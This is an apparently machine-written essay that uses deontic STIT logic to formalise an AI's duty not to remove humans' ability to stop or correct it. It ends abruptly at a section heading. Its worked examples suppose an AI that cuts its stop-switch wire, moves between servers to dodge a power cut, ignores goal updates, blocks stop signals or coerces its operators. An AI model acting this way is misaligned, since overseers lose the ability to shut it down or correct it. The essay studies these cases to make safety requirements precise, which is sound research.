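# An AI's obligation not to take away human abilities, in deontic STIT logic

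## Choices, possible futures and seeing to it that something happens

AI safety researchers call an AI system *corrigible* if it tolerates or assists people's attempts to correct it. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, listed the minimum requirements. A corrigible system tolerates, and preferably assists, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off. It does not try to manipulate or deceive them. It tends to repair safety measures such as shutdown buttons when they break, or at least reports the breakage. It also "must preserve the programmers' ability to correct or shut down the system", even while it builds new subsystems or modifies itself. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, quoted this list as their starting point and remarked that the field still lacked a formal definition of corrigibility.

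The last item on the list is an agent's obligation not to take away what others are able to do. Deontic STIT logic might let us state this obligation exactly. STIT stands for "seeing to it that". STIT logic describes what agents guarantee by choosing among possible futures, and its deontic branch adds what they ought to guarantee. No published paper seems to apply deontic STIT logic to this obligation. The operators below come from the literature, but the formula that combines them and the stop switch example are new.

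### Why a logic of agency

The informal word "preserve" leaves open, for example, whether an AI should repair a shutdown button that it didn't break. According to the list above, a corrigible system should tend to repair it. The entry on corrigibility at Arbital, an online reference on AI alignment, treats rebuilding a destroyed button as a stronger form of corrigibility and leaves it out of the primary specification, since people might prefer an AI that stays passive about its own shutdown. Anyone who writes the demand as a formula has to decide whether it includes repair.

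The demand also puts an ability (the programmers can shut the system down) inside an action (the AI preserves it) inside an obligation (the AI must). Belnap (1991), in *Backwards and Forwards in the Modal Logic of Agency*, argued that statements of obligation and ability both need, as their complement, a sentence about what some agent does. His test for such a sentence is whether one can paraphrase it with "sees to it that". He complained that the dominant philosophical account, which treats actions as a kind of event, explains what follows from "Jones buttered the toast" but not how that sentence contributes to "Jones refrained from buttering the toast". He thought this was partly because sentences have negations and events do not. Negation matters a great deal for a duty *not* to remove an ability, because the "not" can go in more than one place.

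The basic STIT logic used here does not represent intentions, although some later extensions do. Belnap left them out deliberately, so that whether an agent sees to something depends on what its choice guarantees, whatever the agent intended. This omission would be a serious gap for some of the demands on the list. Carey and Everitt point out that corrigibility is partly about intentions, since a corrigible system must not *attempt* to manipulate or deceive. The demand to preserve an ability does not mention attempts, so it fits this logic better than the ban on manipulation does.

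A formula of this kind is meant to state exactly what an AI would be obliged to do, which one can settle without knowing how to build a corrigible system. Two papers address the separate problem of what such a system should want. Soares and colleagues looked for a utility function (a numerical ranking of outcomes that the agent maximises) under which an agent would shut down on request and have no incentive to prevent or provoke the request. They found none that met all their conditions. *Corrigibility Transformation*, a later paper on the design of goals, finds no goals in the existing literature that are both corrigible and competitive with alternatives, and proposes a way to construct them.

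### A stop switch and six histories

An AI runs on a machine that is wired to a stop switch. At the first moment, the AI either keeps the wire or cuts it. At the same moment, the humans specify the AI's task well or badly. If the AI has kept the wire, the humans next either leave the switch alone or press it, which stops the AI. If the AI has cut the wire, nothing the humans do stops it.

| History | AI, first moment | Humans, first moment | Humans, second moment | AI stopped at the third moment? |
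|---|---|---|---|---|
| h₁ | keeps the wire | specify well | press | yes |
| h₂ | keeps the wire | specify well | do not press | no |
| h₃ | keeps the wire | specify badly | press | yes |
| h₄ | keeps the wire | specify badly | do not press | no |
| h₅ | cuts the wire | specify well | no effective choice | no |
| h₆ | cuts the wire | specify badly | no effective choice | no |

The humans could still push the dead switch in h₅ and h₆. A more detailed table would split each of these rows in two, one for pushing and one for not pushing, but the AI keeps running either way, so a single row covers both cases.

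The example has a precedent in the three-step model of Soares and colleagues, in which the agent acts, the programmers press a button or do not, and the agent acts again. The wire example drops the agent's second action, since an intact switch simply works. In the earlier model, the agent observes the button press, whose probability depends on the agent's first action. Carey and Everitt likewise represent the human's request as a variable determined by the rest of the model, because they focus on the agent's decision problem. In the wire example, pressing is the humans' own choice, because a duty about what people are able to do requires a model in which people have options. The table does not rank the six outcomes; utilities are introduced only with the utilitarian oughts.

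### Moments, histories and choices

A *moment* is a point at which agents make choices. A *history* is one complete course of events running through a series of moments. Together they form a tree that branches only towards the future, so several histories may continue from a moment, but each moment has only one past. In the wire example, all six histories run through the first moment, m₀. Four second moments follow, one for each combination of what the AI and the humans did at m₀. When the humans have specified the task well, h₁ and h₂ run through the moment at which the AI has kept the wire, and only h₅ runs through the moment at which the AI has cut it.

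Because the future is open, a sentence about it has no truth value at a moment taken alone. At m₀, "the AI will be stopped" is true on h₁ and false on h₂. The logic therefore evaluates every formula at a pair m/h, a moment together with a history through it. Two operators then compare the histories through the same moment:

- □φ ("φ is settled") is true at m/h if φ is true at m/h′ for every history h′ through m.
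- ◇φ ("φ is possible") is true at m/h if φ is true at m/h′ for at least one history h′ through m.

At m₀ it is possible that the AI will be stopped and possible that it will not. One moment later on h₅, it is settled that the AI will not be stopped.

The logic represents each agent's available choices at a moment as a partition of the histories through that moment, so each history belongs to exactly one choice. At m₀ the AI's choices are {h₁, h₂, h₃, h₄} (keep) and {h₅, h₆} (cut). The humans' choices are {h₁, h₂, h₅} (specify well) and {h₃, h₄, h₆} (specify badly). An agent's choice usually leaves several histories open, and which of them occurs depends on the other agents, later choices and chance. If the partition has only one member, the agent has no real choice at that moment. Belnap suspected that this is true of most people most of the time, and certainly when they are asleep. It is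 also true of the AI once it has acted at m₀.

Two conditions restrict these partitions. Under the first, no agent can choose between two histories that still share the next moment. In the example, h₁ and h₂ run together until the second moment, so at m₀ no agent can choose pressing over not pressing.

The second condition is the *independence of agents*: every combination of choices open to different agents at one moment is possible. More exactly, if one picks any one available choice for each agent, the chosen sets have at least one history in common. Xu, in *Combinations of Stit and Actions*, illustrates the thought with rock-paper-scissors, in which each player can throw any of the three signs whatever the other throws. At m₀ the condition holds. Keeping the wire and a good specification share h₁ and h₂, keeping and a bad one share h₃ and h₄, cutting and a good one share h₅, and cutting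 and a bad one share h₆. As an axiom for the two parties it reads

(◇[AI]φ ∧ ◇[H]ψ) → ◇([AI]φ ∧ [H]ψ),

where H stands for the humans and [i]φ, defined below, means that agent i's choice guarantees φ. If the AI has a choice that guarantees φ and the humans have one that guarantees ψ, then both can make those choices at once.

In *Neighbourhood semantics and axioms for strategic fragment of classical stit logic* (2022), the informal version of the condition is that no agent can, by acting, deprive others of choices available to them. The condition governs only choices made at the same moment, so it does not rule out every way of disabling a stop switch, and the wire example satisfies it. Whether the condition is still too strong is disputed.

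Belnap had doubts about extending this sense of agency to systems like an AI. He set aside the "action" of programs and starter motors as belonging to a wider sense of the word, and he took the branching tree to represent what is objectively open. If a program's code and inputs fix its output, only one of its "choices" is open in that sense. *A Deontic Logic Analysis of Autonomous Systems' Safety* (2020) offers a more modest reading. It applies deontic STIT to agents such as cars in traffic and treats the tree as the result of running a non-deterministic automaton, an abstract machine that can continue in more than one way from the same state. On this reading, the AI has two choices at m₀ in the sense that the description of the system allows both. That seems enough for stating a duty, since whoever writes the rule typically does not know which choice the system will make.

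### Seeing to it, and deliberately seeing to it

The idea of treating "sees to it that" as an operator on sentences is old. Belnap traces it to Anselm of Canterbury around 1100, and finds a modern formula that already combines it with an ought in Stig Kanger's work of 1957. The first version with an explicit semantics, as far as Belnap knew, was Brian Chellas's of 1969, and the basic operator now carries Chellas's name, although his original lacked the independence of agents, as Balbiani, Herzig and Troquard (2007), in *Alternative axiomatics and complexity of deliberative STIT theories*, note. Its truth clause is short:

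- [i]φ is true at m/h if φ is true at m/h′ for every history h′ in the choice that agent i makes at m on h.

In words, agent i's present choice guarantees φ, whatever the others do. The clause has an odd consequence. If φ is settled, every choice of every agent guarantees it, so everyone sees to it that φ. By this standard the AI sees to it that two and two make four. A second operator removes such cases by adding a negative condition:

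- [i]ᵈφ is true at m/h if [i]φ is true at m/h and φ is false at m/h″ for some history h″ through m.

This is the *deliberative* stit, which Franz von Kutschera and John Horty proposed independently and which Horty and Belnap studied at length in *The deliberative stit*. Here "deliberately seeing to it" has only this technical sense and doesn't imply that the agent deliberated. Each operator can be defined from the other using □, since [i]ᵈφ is equivalent to [i]φ ∧ ¬□φ, and [i]φ is equivalent to [i]ᵈφ ∨ □φ.

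Whoever guarantees two things together guarantees each of them, so [i](φ ∧ ψ) implies [i]ψ. The negative condition makes this inference fail for the deliberative operator. When an AI cuts the wire, it deliberately sees to it that there is a switch and its wire will be cut, but it does not deliberately see to it that there is a switch, because the switch is there whatever the AI chooses. Belnap's own example is a man who sees to it that an injured person is bandaged without seeing to it that there is an injured person.

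A group's choice on a history is the set of histories that belong to every member's choice on that history, and [G]φ is true if φ holds on all of them. A group can therefore guarantee things that none of its members can guarantee alone. For example, if a stop switch works only when two engineers both turn their keys, neither engineer's choice guarantees that the AI stops, since the other might not turn the key, but their joint choice to turn both keys does. The symbol H stands for the group of all humans, and the table shows only their joint choices. The group's choices are also independent of the AI's, because each joint choice is a combination of individual choices, and every such combination is compatible with every choice of the AI.

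### The next moment, and who cuts the wire

At m₀ the wire is intact on all six histories. The sentence of interest is about the next moment, so the language needs an operator for it. For convenience, let time be *discrete*, so that each moment on a history has an immediate successor on that history. Then Xφ ("at the next moment, φ") is true at m/h if φ is true at the successor of m on h. Branching-time models do not generally assume discreteness. *A Neutral Temporal Deontic STIT Logic* (van Berkel and Lyon 2019), for instance, uses operators for "always going to be" and "always has been" instead.

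Let c be "the wire is cut", and suppose a cut wire stays cut. At m₀, Xc is true on h₅ and h₆ and false on the other four histories. The table gives the operators' values at m₀, and also one step later on the histories in which the AI has cut the wire.

| Formula | m₀, on h₁ to h₄ | m₀, on h₅ and h₆ | Second moment, on h₅ and h₆ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xc | false | true | true |
| □Xc | false | false | true |
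| [AI]Xc | false | true | true |
| [AI]ᵈXc | false | true | false |
| [H]Xc | false | false | true |
| [H]ᵈXc | false | false | false |

In the middle column, the AI's choice on h₅ is {h₅, h₆}. Xc is true on both histories, so [AI]Xc is true. Xc is false on h₁, so it was not settled that the wire would be cut, and [AI]ᵈXc is true too. The humans' choice on h₅ is {h₁, h₂, h₅}, which includes histories on which the wire survives, so they do not see to it that the wire will be cut. On the first four histories, the AI deliberately sees to it that the wire will not be cut, so [AI]ᵈ¬Xc is true.

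One step later, the wire is cut for good. Under the Chellas operator, the AI and the humans now both see to it that the wire will be cut, which is plainly not a useful thing to hold against the humans. Under the deliberative operator, neither does, not even the AI that cut it. This would be the wrong result for assigning blame after the event. Belnap's 1991 operator, the *achievement* stit, would still apply to the AI, because it is based on an earlier choice that secured the present fact. But an obligation has to apply to a choice while the agent can still make it, so the deliberative operator at m₀ is the one to use.

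The order of □ and X also matters. On h₅ at m₀, X□Xc is true because at the next moment it will be settled that the wire stays cut. But □Xc is false because at m₀ the AI could still keep the wire.

Operators for different agents can be nested. For [AI][H]φ to be true at m₀ on h₅, [H]φ must be true on both histories in the AI's choice, h₅ and h₆. The table shows that the humans' choice is {h₁, h₂, h₅} on h₅ and {h₃, h₄, h₆} on h₆, so φ must hold on all six histories. [AI][H]φ is therefore true only if φ is settled. Balbiani and colleagues prove that, in general, □φ and [1][0]φ have the same truth value when the two agents are independent. The AI cannot make the humans' present choice for them, though its own present choice can leave them with a dead switch at the next moment.

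Van Berkel and Lyon (2020), in *The Varieties of Ought-implies-Can and Deontic STIT Logic*, represent the ought with an operator ⊗, relative to an agent. The formula ⊗φ is true for the AI at a moment if φ holds in every situation that is ideal for the AI from the standpoint of that moment. A model specifies which situations are ideal without using utilities to select them.

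## How the human ability to stop or correct an AI is expressed

Stating an obligation about an ability requires a formula for the ability, and that formula has to connect the outcome with something the humans could choose. The simplest candidate for "the humans can stop the AI" is ◇Xs, where s means that the AI is stopped, but it lacks this connection. It is true whenever the AI might stop at the next moment, for instance because a fuse might blow, even if no human could stop it.

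### Ability as the possibility of guaranteeing

The philosopher Anthony Kenny argued in the 1970s that no ordinary possibility operator captures ability. Bentzen (2009), in *Stit, Iit, and Deontic Logic for Action Types*, reports the two inferences that Kenny objected to. The first goes from "φ" to "φ is possible". A darts player who hits the bull's-eye by luck does not thereby have the ability to hit it. The second goes from "φ or ψ is possible" to "φ is possible or ψ is possible". Kenny's counterexample is a person with a pack of cards who can pick a card that is red or black on request, but cannot pick a red one on request or a black one on request.

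An ordinary possibility operator applied to φ means that φ is true in at least one situation in some range. Leaving the actual situation out of the range blocks the first inference. The second inference holds whatever the range, because if the card is red or black in a situation, it is either red in that situation or black in it.

Mark Brown answered Kenny in 1988 by quantifying twice: an agent is able to bring about φ if *some* action open to the agent is such that *all* of its outcomes make φ true. John Horty expressed the same idea in STIT by stacking two operators:

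- ◇[i]φ is true at m/h if, on at least one history through m, agent i's choice guarantees φ.

For each choice available to agent i, there is a history on which i makes it, so the formula means that i has a choice that guarantees φ. Ramírez Abarca (2023) calls this *causal ability* in *Logics of Responsibility* because it leaves out intentions and beliefs.

To test the analysis on the cards, suppose that a player either asks for a card or declines, and that the dealer shuffles only after she asks. There are three histories: she asks and gets a red card (r), she asks and gets a black one (b), or she declines (n). Her choices are {r, b} and {n}. "The card is red or black" is true on both r and b, so asking guarantees it. "The card is red" is false on b and n, so neither choice guarantees it, and the same goes for black. Under the formula, she therefore has the first ability but not the other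 two, as Kenny wanted. His first inference also fails, because on r she gets a red card but has no choice that guarantees one.

The late shuffle matters because if the cards already lay face down on the table, some would be red, and picking one of those would guarantee red. Under the formula, the player would then have an ability she did not know how to use. The same problem arises with the ways humans can lose control.

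### The ability to stop

The ability to stop the AI is ◇[H]Xs: the humans, as a group, have a choice that guarantees that the AI is stopped at the next moment. The wire example gives these values:

| Moment | Humans' choices | ◇[H]Xs |
|---|---|---|
| First moment, m₀ | {h₁, h₂, h₅}, {h₃, h₄, h₆} | false |
| Second moment, wire kept, good specification | {h₁}, {h₂} | true |
| Second moment, wire kept, bad specification | {h₃}, {h₄} | true |
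| Second moment, wire cut | {h₅} or {h₆}, depending on the specification | false |

The formula is false at m₀ because nobody can stop the AI by the second moment, whatever happens to the wire. The ability arises one step later, on the histories in which the AI keeps the wire. An ability cannot vary between histories at a single moment. *Neighbourhood semantics and axioms for strategic fragment of classical stit logic*, which axiomatises ◇[i] as a single operator, includes this principle as the axiom that if an agent has an ability at a moment, it is settled that the agent has it.

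This is ability in a particular situation, which Bentzen distinguishes from general capability with the example of a swimmer who has no water to swim in. Likewise, an engineer who knows how to operate stop switches has no ability, in this sense, to stop an AI whose switch does not work.

The Chellas formula ◇[H]Xs expresses this ability better than the deliberative ◇[H]ᵈXs, which absurdly implies that an AI that switches itself off for good takes away the humans' ability to shut it down. One moment after the AI switches itself off, it is settled that it stays off, so the humans cannot *deliberately* see to it that it is stopped, and ◇[H]ᵈXs is false. The reason to prefer the deliberative version is that ◇[H]Xs is also true when the AI is going to stop anyway, for example because its power supply is about to run out, and it seems strange to call that an ability.

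### The ability to correct, and the AI's cooperation

Let c now mean that the AI's goals are as the humans specify, rather than that the wire is cut. The ability to correct the AI is then ◇[H]Xc. The humans must have fixed the specification beforehand. Otherwise they could make c true by rewriting the specification to match the AI's existing goals, and the formula could be true even if they were unable to change those goals.

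As in Kenny's card example, retraining might guarantee that the AI ends up with one of two goals without guaranteeing either one in particular. *A Logic of Inability* (Wang 2026) calls this coarse-grained control. If the specification names one of the two goals, coarse-grained control is not enough to make ◇[H]Xc true.

Suppose the AI's present goals are wrong. At the same moment, the humans choose whether to send a new specification and the AI chooses whether to accept updates. The goals will be right only if the humans send the specification and the AI accepts it. By the independence of agents, the AI can ignore an update that the humans send, so sending it does not guarantee that the goals will be right, and ◇[H]Xc is false. The humans and the AI together can correct the goals, but the humans alone never had that ability, even if the AI has accepted every update so far. An AI that ignores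 the next update therefore takes no ability away from them, however badly it behaves in other respects.

If the AI can block the signal at the moment someone presses the switch, pressing it does not guarantee that the AI stops, so ◇[H]Xs is false. This holds even if the AI lets every signal through, because stopping it still depends on the AI's choice.

The humans could make the AI's consent unnecessary, say by overwriting its parameters while it is switched off. Whether overwriting produces the specified goals depends on the technique, so ◇[H]Xc can also be false because the technique doesn't guarantee them. When ◇[H]Xc is false, the humans lack only the AI's cooperation if they and the AI have a joint choice that guarantees c. If there is no such choice, the AI's cooperation would not be enough.

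### Chance and the sceptic

Guaranteeing an outcome is a demanding standard, and Bentzen takes one objection to it seriously. An *ability sceptic* holds that nobody ever guarantees anything, because a freak quantum event might always disintegrate the agent in the middle of the act. If the model contains a history for each such event, ◇[H]Xs is false of every switch. Bentzen doubts that he has a completely convincing reply within the theory and offers a pragmatic one, that a model should contain only the factors relevant to the situation, as courts ignore improbable quantum events. This seems good enough for a switch that fails once in a billion presses. If a switch fails once in a hundred, somebody has to decide whether the failure belongs in the model, because the logic doesn't settle that.

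Other accounts of ability require less than a guarantee. The essay *Ability, control, and chance* considers Bob, who could press a button that might make him hit the bull's-eye but more likely would not. On its account, Bob has an "effective" ability to hit the bull's-eye, though the essay raises the worry that he should not count as able. Under the Brown and Horty analysis, he lacks the ability. This stricter verdict seems right for a safety requirement insofar as nobody would install a stop button that usually does nothing. However, the formula does not allow for degrees of ability. If the model includes the failures, a switch that works 99 times in 100 fails to give the humans the ability, just as one that works once in 100 does.

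Bentzen also concedes that "can" seems to apply more naturally to types of action, such as swimming, than to sentences about outcomes. This matters less for stopping an AI, because people care about that outcome and will take any action that achieves it.

### Opposed abilities

The independence of agents has a consequence for who can hold which ability. Suppose, for contradiction, that at some moment the humans can guarantee that the AI is stopped and the AI can guarantee that it is not:

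1. ◇[H]Xs and ◇[AI]X¬s are both true (assumption).
2. ◇([AI]X¬s ∧ [H]Xs) is true, by the independence axiom. So there is a history h on which both parties make the choices in question.
3. Whatever a choice guarantees is true on every history in that choice, and h belongs to both choices. So X¬s and Xs are both true on h.
4. Only one moment comes next on h, and the AI would be both stopped and not stopped there, which is impossible.

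Hence ◇[H]Xs implies ¬◇[AI]X¬s. If the humans can stop the AI, the AI cannot ensure that it continues. Herzig and Lorini (2009) list the general principle, which holds for any two groups with no member in common, among the valid formulas of STIT in *Logics of individual and collective intentionality*. They also prove its counterpart in Coalition Logic, a logic of what groups can ensure at the next step.

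The implication can also be used in the other direction. At m₀ the AI can choose to cut the wire, which guarantees that it will not be stopped at the third moment. So no choice the humans have at m₀ guarantees that it will be stopped then. The table of histories shows this, since both of the humans' choices contain a history on which the wire is cut.

The derivation does not depend on one party being an AI. Suppose that one operator has a switch that stops the AI and another has an override that keeps it running. The model must assign an outcome to the case where both act at the same moment. Whether the AI stops or keeps running, one operator has failed to guarantee their result, so at most one of them is able to get their way *whatever the other does*. An AI obliged to preserve both abilities at the same moment would therefore have conflicting duties. The conflict disappears if the abilities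 belong to different moments, for example if the override works now and the switch works a minute later.

Bentzen also derives the stronger result that if one agent can guarantee φ and can also guarantee its negation, no other agent can guarantee either. Applying this to theology, he concludes that there can be at most one omnipotent god, and that no other agent could then guarantee or prevent anything. In the wire example, the humans have this control at the second moment if the wire is intact, since pressing guarantees that the AI stops and not pressing guarantees that it keeps running. The AI then cannot guarantee even its own shutdown. If it had its own off switch, the humans could no longer guarantee that it keeps running, but they could still stop it, because two agents can both be able to guarantee the *same* outcome (◇[H]Xs and ◇[AI]Xs are compatible).

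### What follows from inability

After the AI cuts the wire, the humans are unable to stop it, written ¬◇[H]Xs. Wang studies inability in its own right within Coalition Logic, where a group is unable to ensure φ if it has no joint action that guarantees φ whatever everyone else does. Herzig and Lorini translate Coalition Logic's "group C can ensure φ" into STIT as ◇[C]Xφ, so Wang's inability corresponds to ¬◇[C]Xφ. Wang acknowledges that this adds no expressive power to the logic, but the laws of inability collected in the paper are easy to reverse by mistake.

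If all humans together cannot guarantee that the AI is stopped, no smaller group of them can either, because a group can guarantee anything that some of its members can guarantee without the others.

An agent that cannot guarantee a goal also cannot guarantee any stronger goal. If humans cannot guarantee that the AI is stopped, they cannot guarantee that it is stopped and that the hospital relying on it keeps its records. The converse fails, because humans may be able to stop the AI but not without losing the records. ◇[H]Xs would therefore stay true even if the AI made every shutdown ruinous. An agent that can guarantee each of two results may also be unable to guarantee both together. In one of Wang's models, an agent can guarantee p by one action and q by another, but no action guarantees both. Similarly, humans who only have time either to cut the AI's power or to rewrite its goals can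 stop it or correct it, but not both.

The law most relevant to AI is a negative one. From the fact that a group cannot guarantee φ, it does not follow that its opponents can guarantee ¬φ. Wang proves this with matching pennies, a game in which two players each choose heads or tails at the same time and one of them wins if the choices match. A version with a stop switch has the AI moving its process to one of two servers while the humans cut the power to one of them:

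| | AI moves to server 1 | AI moves to server 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans cut server 1** | stopped | keeps running |
| **Humans cut server 2** | keeps running | stopped |

Each row contains a cell in which the AI keeps running, so no choice by the humans guarantees a stop, and ◇[H]Xs is false. Each column contains a cell in which the AI is stopped, so no choice by the AI guarantees that it keeps running, and ◇[AI]X¬s is also false. If the humans could also cut both servers at once, that choice would add a third row with the AI stopped in both cells, and the humans would have the ability to stop it.

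As the previous section showed, if humans can stop the AI, then the AI cannot ensure that it continues whatever they do. The game shows that the converse is false, because the AI can lack this power even when the humans have no power to stop it. A developer who has verified only that an AI has no sure way to evade shutdown has therefore not yet verified that anyone can shut it down. Wang similarly warns that, under safety requirements of this form, a system that cannot guarantee harm may still be involved in outcomes where harm occurs.

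In the two-server game, the humans have only the weaker power that Herzig and Lorini, following game theory, call β-ability. For every choice the AI can make, there is a human choice that would stop it. The stronger α-ability, which ◇[H]Xs expresses, requires a single human choice that works against all of the AI's choices. β-ability would be enough if the humans could see which server the AI had moved to before they cut the power, but when both sides choose at the same moment, the humans have to guess which server it is moving to.

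### Groups and their members

A group may be able to do what none of its members can do alone, as with the two engineers and their keys. Herzig and Lorini give another example, in which two people each decide whether to water a plant that survives only if exactly one of them does. Together they can keep the plant alive or kill it, but neither can guarantee either result alone. Even if both want it to live, they may kill it because each expects the other to water it. The formula for group ability is true whenever a suitable joint choice exists, even if the members could not agree on it in time.

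This makes ◇[H]Xs easy to satisfy. If stopping an AI required the staff of forty data centres in rival countries to unplug their machines at the same time, the humans would still be able to stop it, because they have a joint choice that does so. A single operator with a working switch is also enough to make the formula true of humanity as a group. The other humans are then *free riders*, a term Bentzen takes from earlier STIT theorists for members of a group whose choices are not needed for the result.

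If ¬◇[H]Xs is true, no human or group of humans can stop the AI. An AI could disable nine of ten stop switches, or leave only a shutdown procedure that no real organisation could coordinate, and ◇[H]Xs could still be true. A stricter rule could protect ◇[O]Xs instead, where O is a smaller group, such as the operators on duty. Since ◇[O]Xs implies ◇[H]Xs, whatever deprives humanity of the ability also deprives the operators of it, but the operators can lose it in many more ways, some of which have nothing to do with the AI. The operators' choice must work whatever all other humans do, so ◇[O]Xs is false if a colleague outside the group can hold the cover of the switch shut.

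## Why an AI can remove a later ability but not a present one

The formula ¬◇[H]Xs means that the humans cannot stop the AI. The formula [AI]ᵈ¬◇[H]Xs, which seems to express that the AI takes this ability away, is a contradiction. No AI can make it true, whatever it does to the switch, so a duty defined as an obligation to keep it false forbids nothing.

### The formula that cannot be true

The trouble comes from the operator ◇. An ability, as noted earlier, cannot vary between the histories through one moment. Any formula ◇ψ is likewise true on all of them or on none, because it only requires ψ to be true on at least one. The positive half of this is the principle

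◇ψ → □◇ψ.

It is an axiom of the temporal logic of van Berkel and Lyon, and Balbiani and colleagues derive it from axioms about two or more agents alone. The negative half, ¬◇ψ → □¬◇ψ, holds for the same reason. Now let ψ be [H]φ, where φ is any outcome:

1. Suppose that [AI]ᵈ¬◇[H]φ is true at m/h. By the definition of the deliberative operator, [AI]¬◇[H]φ is true there and □¬◇[H]φ is false.
2. Whatever the AI's choice guarantees is true on h itself, so ¬◇[H]φ is true at m/h.
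3. By the negative half of the principle, □¬◇[H]φ is true at m/h, which contradicts step 1.

Hence ¬[AI]ᵈ¬◇[H]φ is true at every moment, on every history, in every model. It is therefore true in every ideal situation, whichever those are, so the obligation ⊗¬[AI]ᵈ¬◇[H]φ holds trivially. The AI complies with it whether or not it cuts the wire.

Going back to the plain operator does not help, because [AI]¬◇[H]φ is equivalent to ¬◇[H]φ. Step 2 shows that the first formula implies the second. Conversely, if the humans lack the ability, it is settled that they lack it, and every choice guarantees what is settled. Replacing the AI in the formula with any other agent, including the humans themselves, would therefore not change its truth value.

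In the wire example, the humans lack the ability at m₀, so [AI]¬◇[H]Xs is true there on all six histories, including the four on which the AI keeps the wire. The formula [AI]ᵈ¬◇[H]Xs is false on all six, including the two on which the AI cuts the wire, so each formula has the same truth value whichever choice the AI makes.

The plain version of the obligation, ⊗¬[AI]¬◇[H]φ, reduces to ⊗◇[H]φ. In van Berkel and Lyon's temporal logic, the ideal situations all lie within the present moment, where the ability is settled, so the formula is equivalent to the statement that the humans have the ability now. If ideal situations could lie outside the moment, the formula would mean that ideally the humans would have the ability, but the AI's present choice still could not affect whether they have it.

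### What one agent can guarantee about another

A related, much earlier impossibility result concerns what other agents *do* rather than what they are able to do. *In the realm of agents* (Belnap and Perloff, 1993) proved that no agent can see to it that a different agent sees to something. The proof for the deliberative operator is short. If [AI]ᵈ[H]ᵈφ is true, so is [AI][H]φ, which for independent agents means that φ is settled. But [AI]ᵈ[H]ᵈφ also implies [H]ᵈφ, which requires that φ is not settled.

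This proof needs the independence of agents, whereas the proof about ability did not.

Belnap and Perloff grant that the everyday sentence makes sense, and use characters from *The Three Musketeers* to work out what it could mean. When Queen Anne sends d'Artagnan to fetch her diamond tags and he does, people say she saw to it that he fetched them. On their analysis, her order guaranteed only that he was *obliged* to fetch them, and whether he did was up to him.

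Their operator, the achievement stit, refers to an earlier choice, so their theorem also covers an agent who acts before the other one does. The corresponding result for the operators used here is that [AI]X[H]ᵈφ is never true. For example, an AI can leave people with a working switch, but it cannot guarantee that they will deliberately use it. If the AI's choice guaranteed that the humans would deliberately see to φ at the next moment, φ would hold on every history through that moment. φ would then be settled, so the humans could not deliberately see to it.

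By contrast, an agent can prevent another agent's later choice. In another of the examples, the Count de Wardes kidnaps Madame Bonacieux and thereby sees to it that she does not keep a rendezvous. Belnap and Perloff regard this as possible. The kidnapping comes before the choice that would have brought her there. If they had chosen at the same moment, independence would have allowed both choices together, so his could not have guaranteed her absence.

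Between making someone act and preventing them lies what Belnap and Perloff call *forced choice*. Cardinal Richelieu cannot see to it that Monsieur Bonacieux agrees to spy on his wife. He can see to it that Bonacieux *either* agrees to spy *or* goes back to his cell. The general form is

[α]([β]φ₁ ∨ [β]φ₂),

where α settles that β will take one of two options but not which one. Belnap and Perloff found it surprising that this form can represent such cases when [α][β]φ, read with their operator, never can. They also describe a nastier version, in which Richelieu leaves Bonacieux to choose between facing the executioner and entering the forced choice.

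Keeping the wire has the same structure. On h₁ to h₄, the AI deliberately sees to it that at the next moment the humans will either stop it or let it run, that is, [AI]ᵈX([H]ᵈXs ∨ [H]ᵈX¬s). Nobody would object to that. The formula also covers an AI that forces people to either let it run or stop it with terrible consequences. In both cases the humans can still stop the AI, because one of their options guarantees that it stops. So a forced choice can be coercive without removing the ability expressed by ◇[H]Xs.

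### Moving the loss to the next moment

The kidnapping suggests the repair. What an agent can take away is an option that another agent would have had later. Let

L = X¬◇[H]Xs.

L is true at m/h if, at the next moment on h, the humans have no choice that guarantees that the AI is stopped one moment after that. At m₀ in the wire example it has these values:

| History | Second moment reached | Humans' choices there | ◇[H]Xs there | L at m₀ |
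|---|---|---|---|---|
| h₁ | wire kept, good specification | {h₁}, {h₂} | true | false |
| h₂ | wire kept, good specification | {h₁}, {h₂} | true | false |
| h₃ | wire kept, bad specification | {h₃}, {h₄} | true | false |
| h₄ | wire kept, bad specification | {h₃}, {h₄} | true | false |
| h₅ | wire cut, good specification | {h₅} | false | true |
| h₆ | wire cut, bad specification | {h₆} | false | true |

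L is true on exactly the histories on which the AI cuts the wire, h₅ and h₆. The AI's choice on these histories is {h₅, h₆}, so [AI]L is true on both. L is false on h₁, so L was not settled, and [AI]ᵈL is also true on h₅ and h₆. On the other four histories, the AI deliberately sees to it that the loss does not occur. The humans' choice at m₀ guarantees neither L nor ¬L, because each of their specifications is compatible with both keeping and cutting the wire.

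The principle that defeated the untimed formula still applies, but one moment later. At each second moment it is settled whether the humans can stop the AI. At m₀ it is not yet settled which second moment will come, and the AI's choice narrows that down because no agent can choose between histories that still share the next moment. Rong and Ding (2025), in *A discrete-time temporal deontic STIT logic based on interpreted systems*, express this condition by requiring that if two histories are still together at the next stage, every agent acted the same way on both at the current one. Each next moment therefore falls entirely inside one of the AI's choices. Cutting leaves two of the four second moments open, and the humans lack the ability to stop the AI at both.

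[AI]ᵈL is therefore true exactly when the humans lack the ability at every next moment that the AI's choice leaves open and have it at some next moment that the choice rules out.

The X has to stand outside the ◇. With both Xs inside it, the formula ¬◇[H]XXs means that no choice the humans have now guarantees that the AI is stopped two moments from now. Because this formula begins with ¬◇, it is settled like any other present inability. At m₀ it is true on all six histories, whatever the AI does to the wire.

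Rong and Ding use X in the same way for legal duties. They want to represent what the legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld called a *power*, the ability to change someone's legal position. A phone's owner, for example, can end another person's duty not to sell it by giving that person the phone. In Rong and Ding's logic, nothing anyone does at a moment can change what an agent ought to do at that moment. But the owner can ensure that the duty no longer exists at the next moment, and they write such a power as ◇[a]Xφ. They concede that using one X is somewhat arbitrary, because bringing something about in two steps can be a power too. L is arbitrary in the same way, because it covers only losses that have taken effect by the next moment. Whoever builds the model decides how much time a moment represents.

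Other logics build the move to the next state into the operator for action. *Xstit*, one of the systems in *Cut-free Calculi and Relational Semantics for Temporal STIT Logics* (2019), has an operator for what a group sees to in the next state, motivated by the observation that agency in computer science is largely about affecting next states. The Coalition Logic that Wang uses also builds in this move. Its formula ⟨AI⟩¬⟨H⟩s means that the AI can bring about a state in which the humans cannot ensure a stop, which in STIT is ◇[AI]L. But Coalition Logic expresses only that the AI *can* do this, and a duty not to do it needs a formula for the AI actually doing it.

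[AI]ᵈL is such a formula. It can be true or false depending on what the AI chooses, so an obligation about it can forbid something. The negation and the ought can be placed in different ways, which yield three different duties.

### Whether agents can block each other at the same moment

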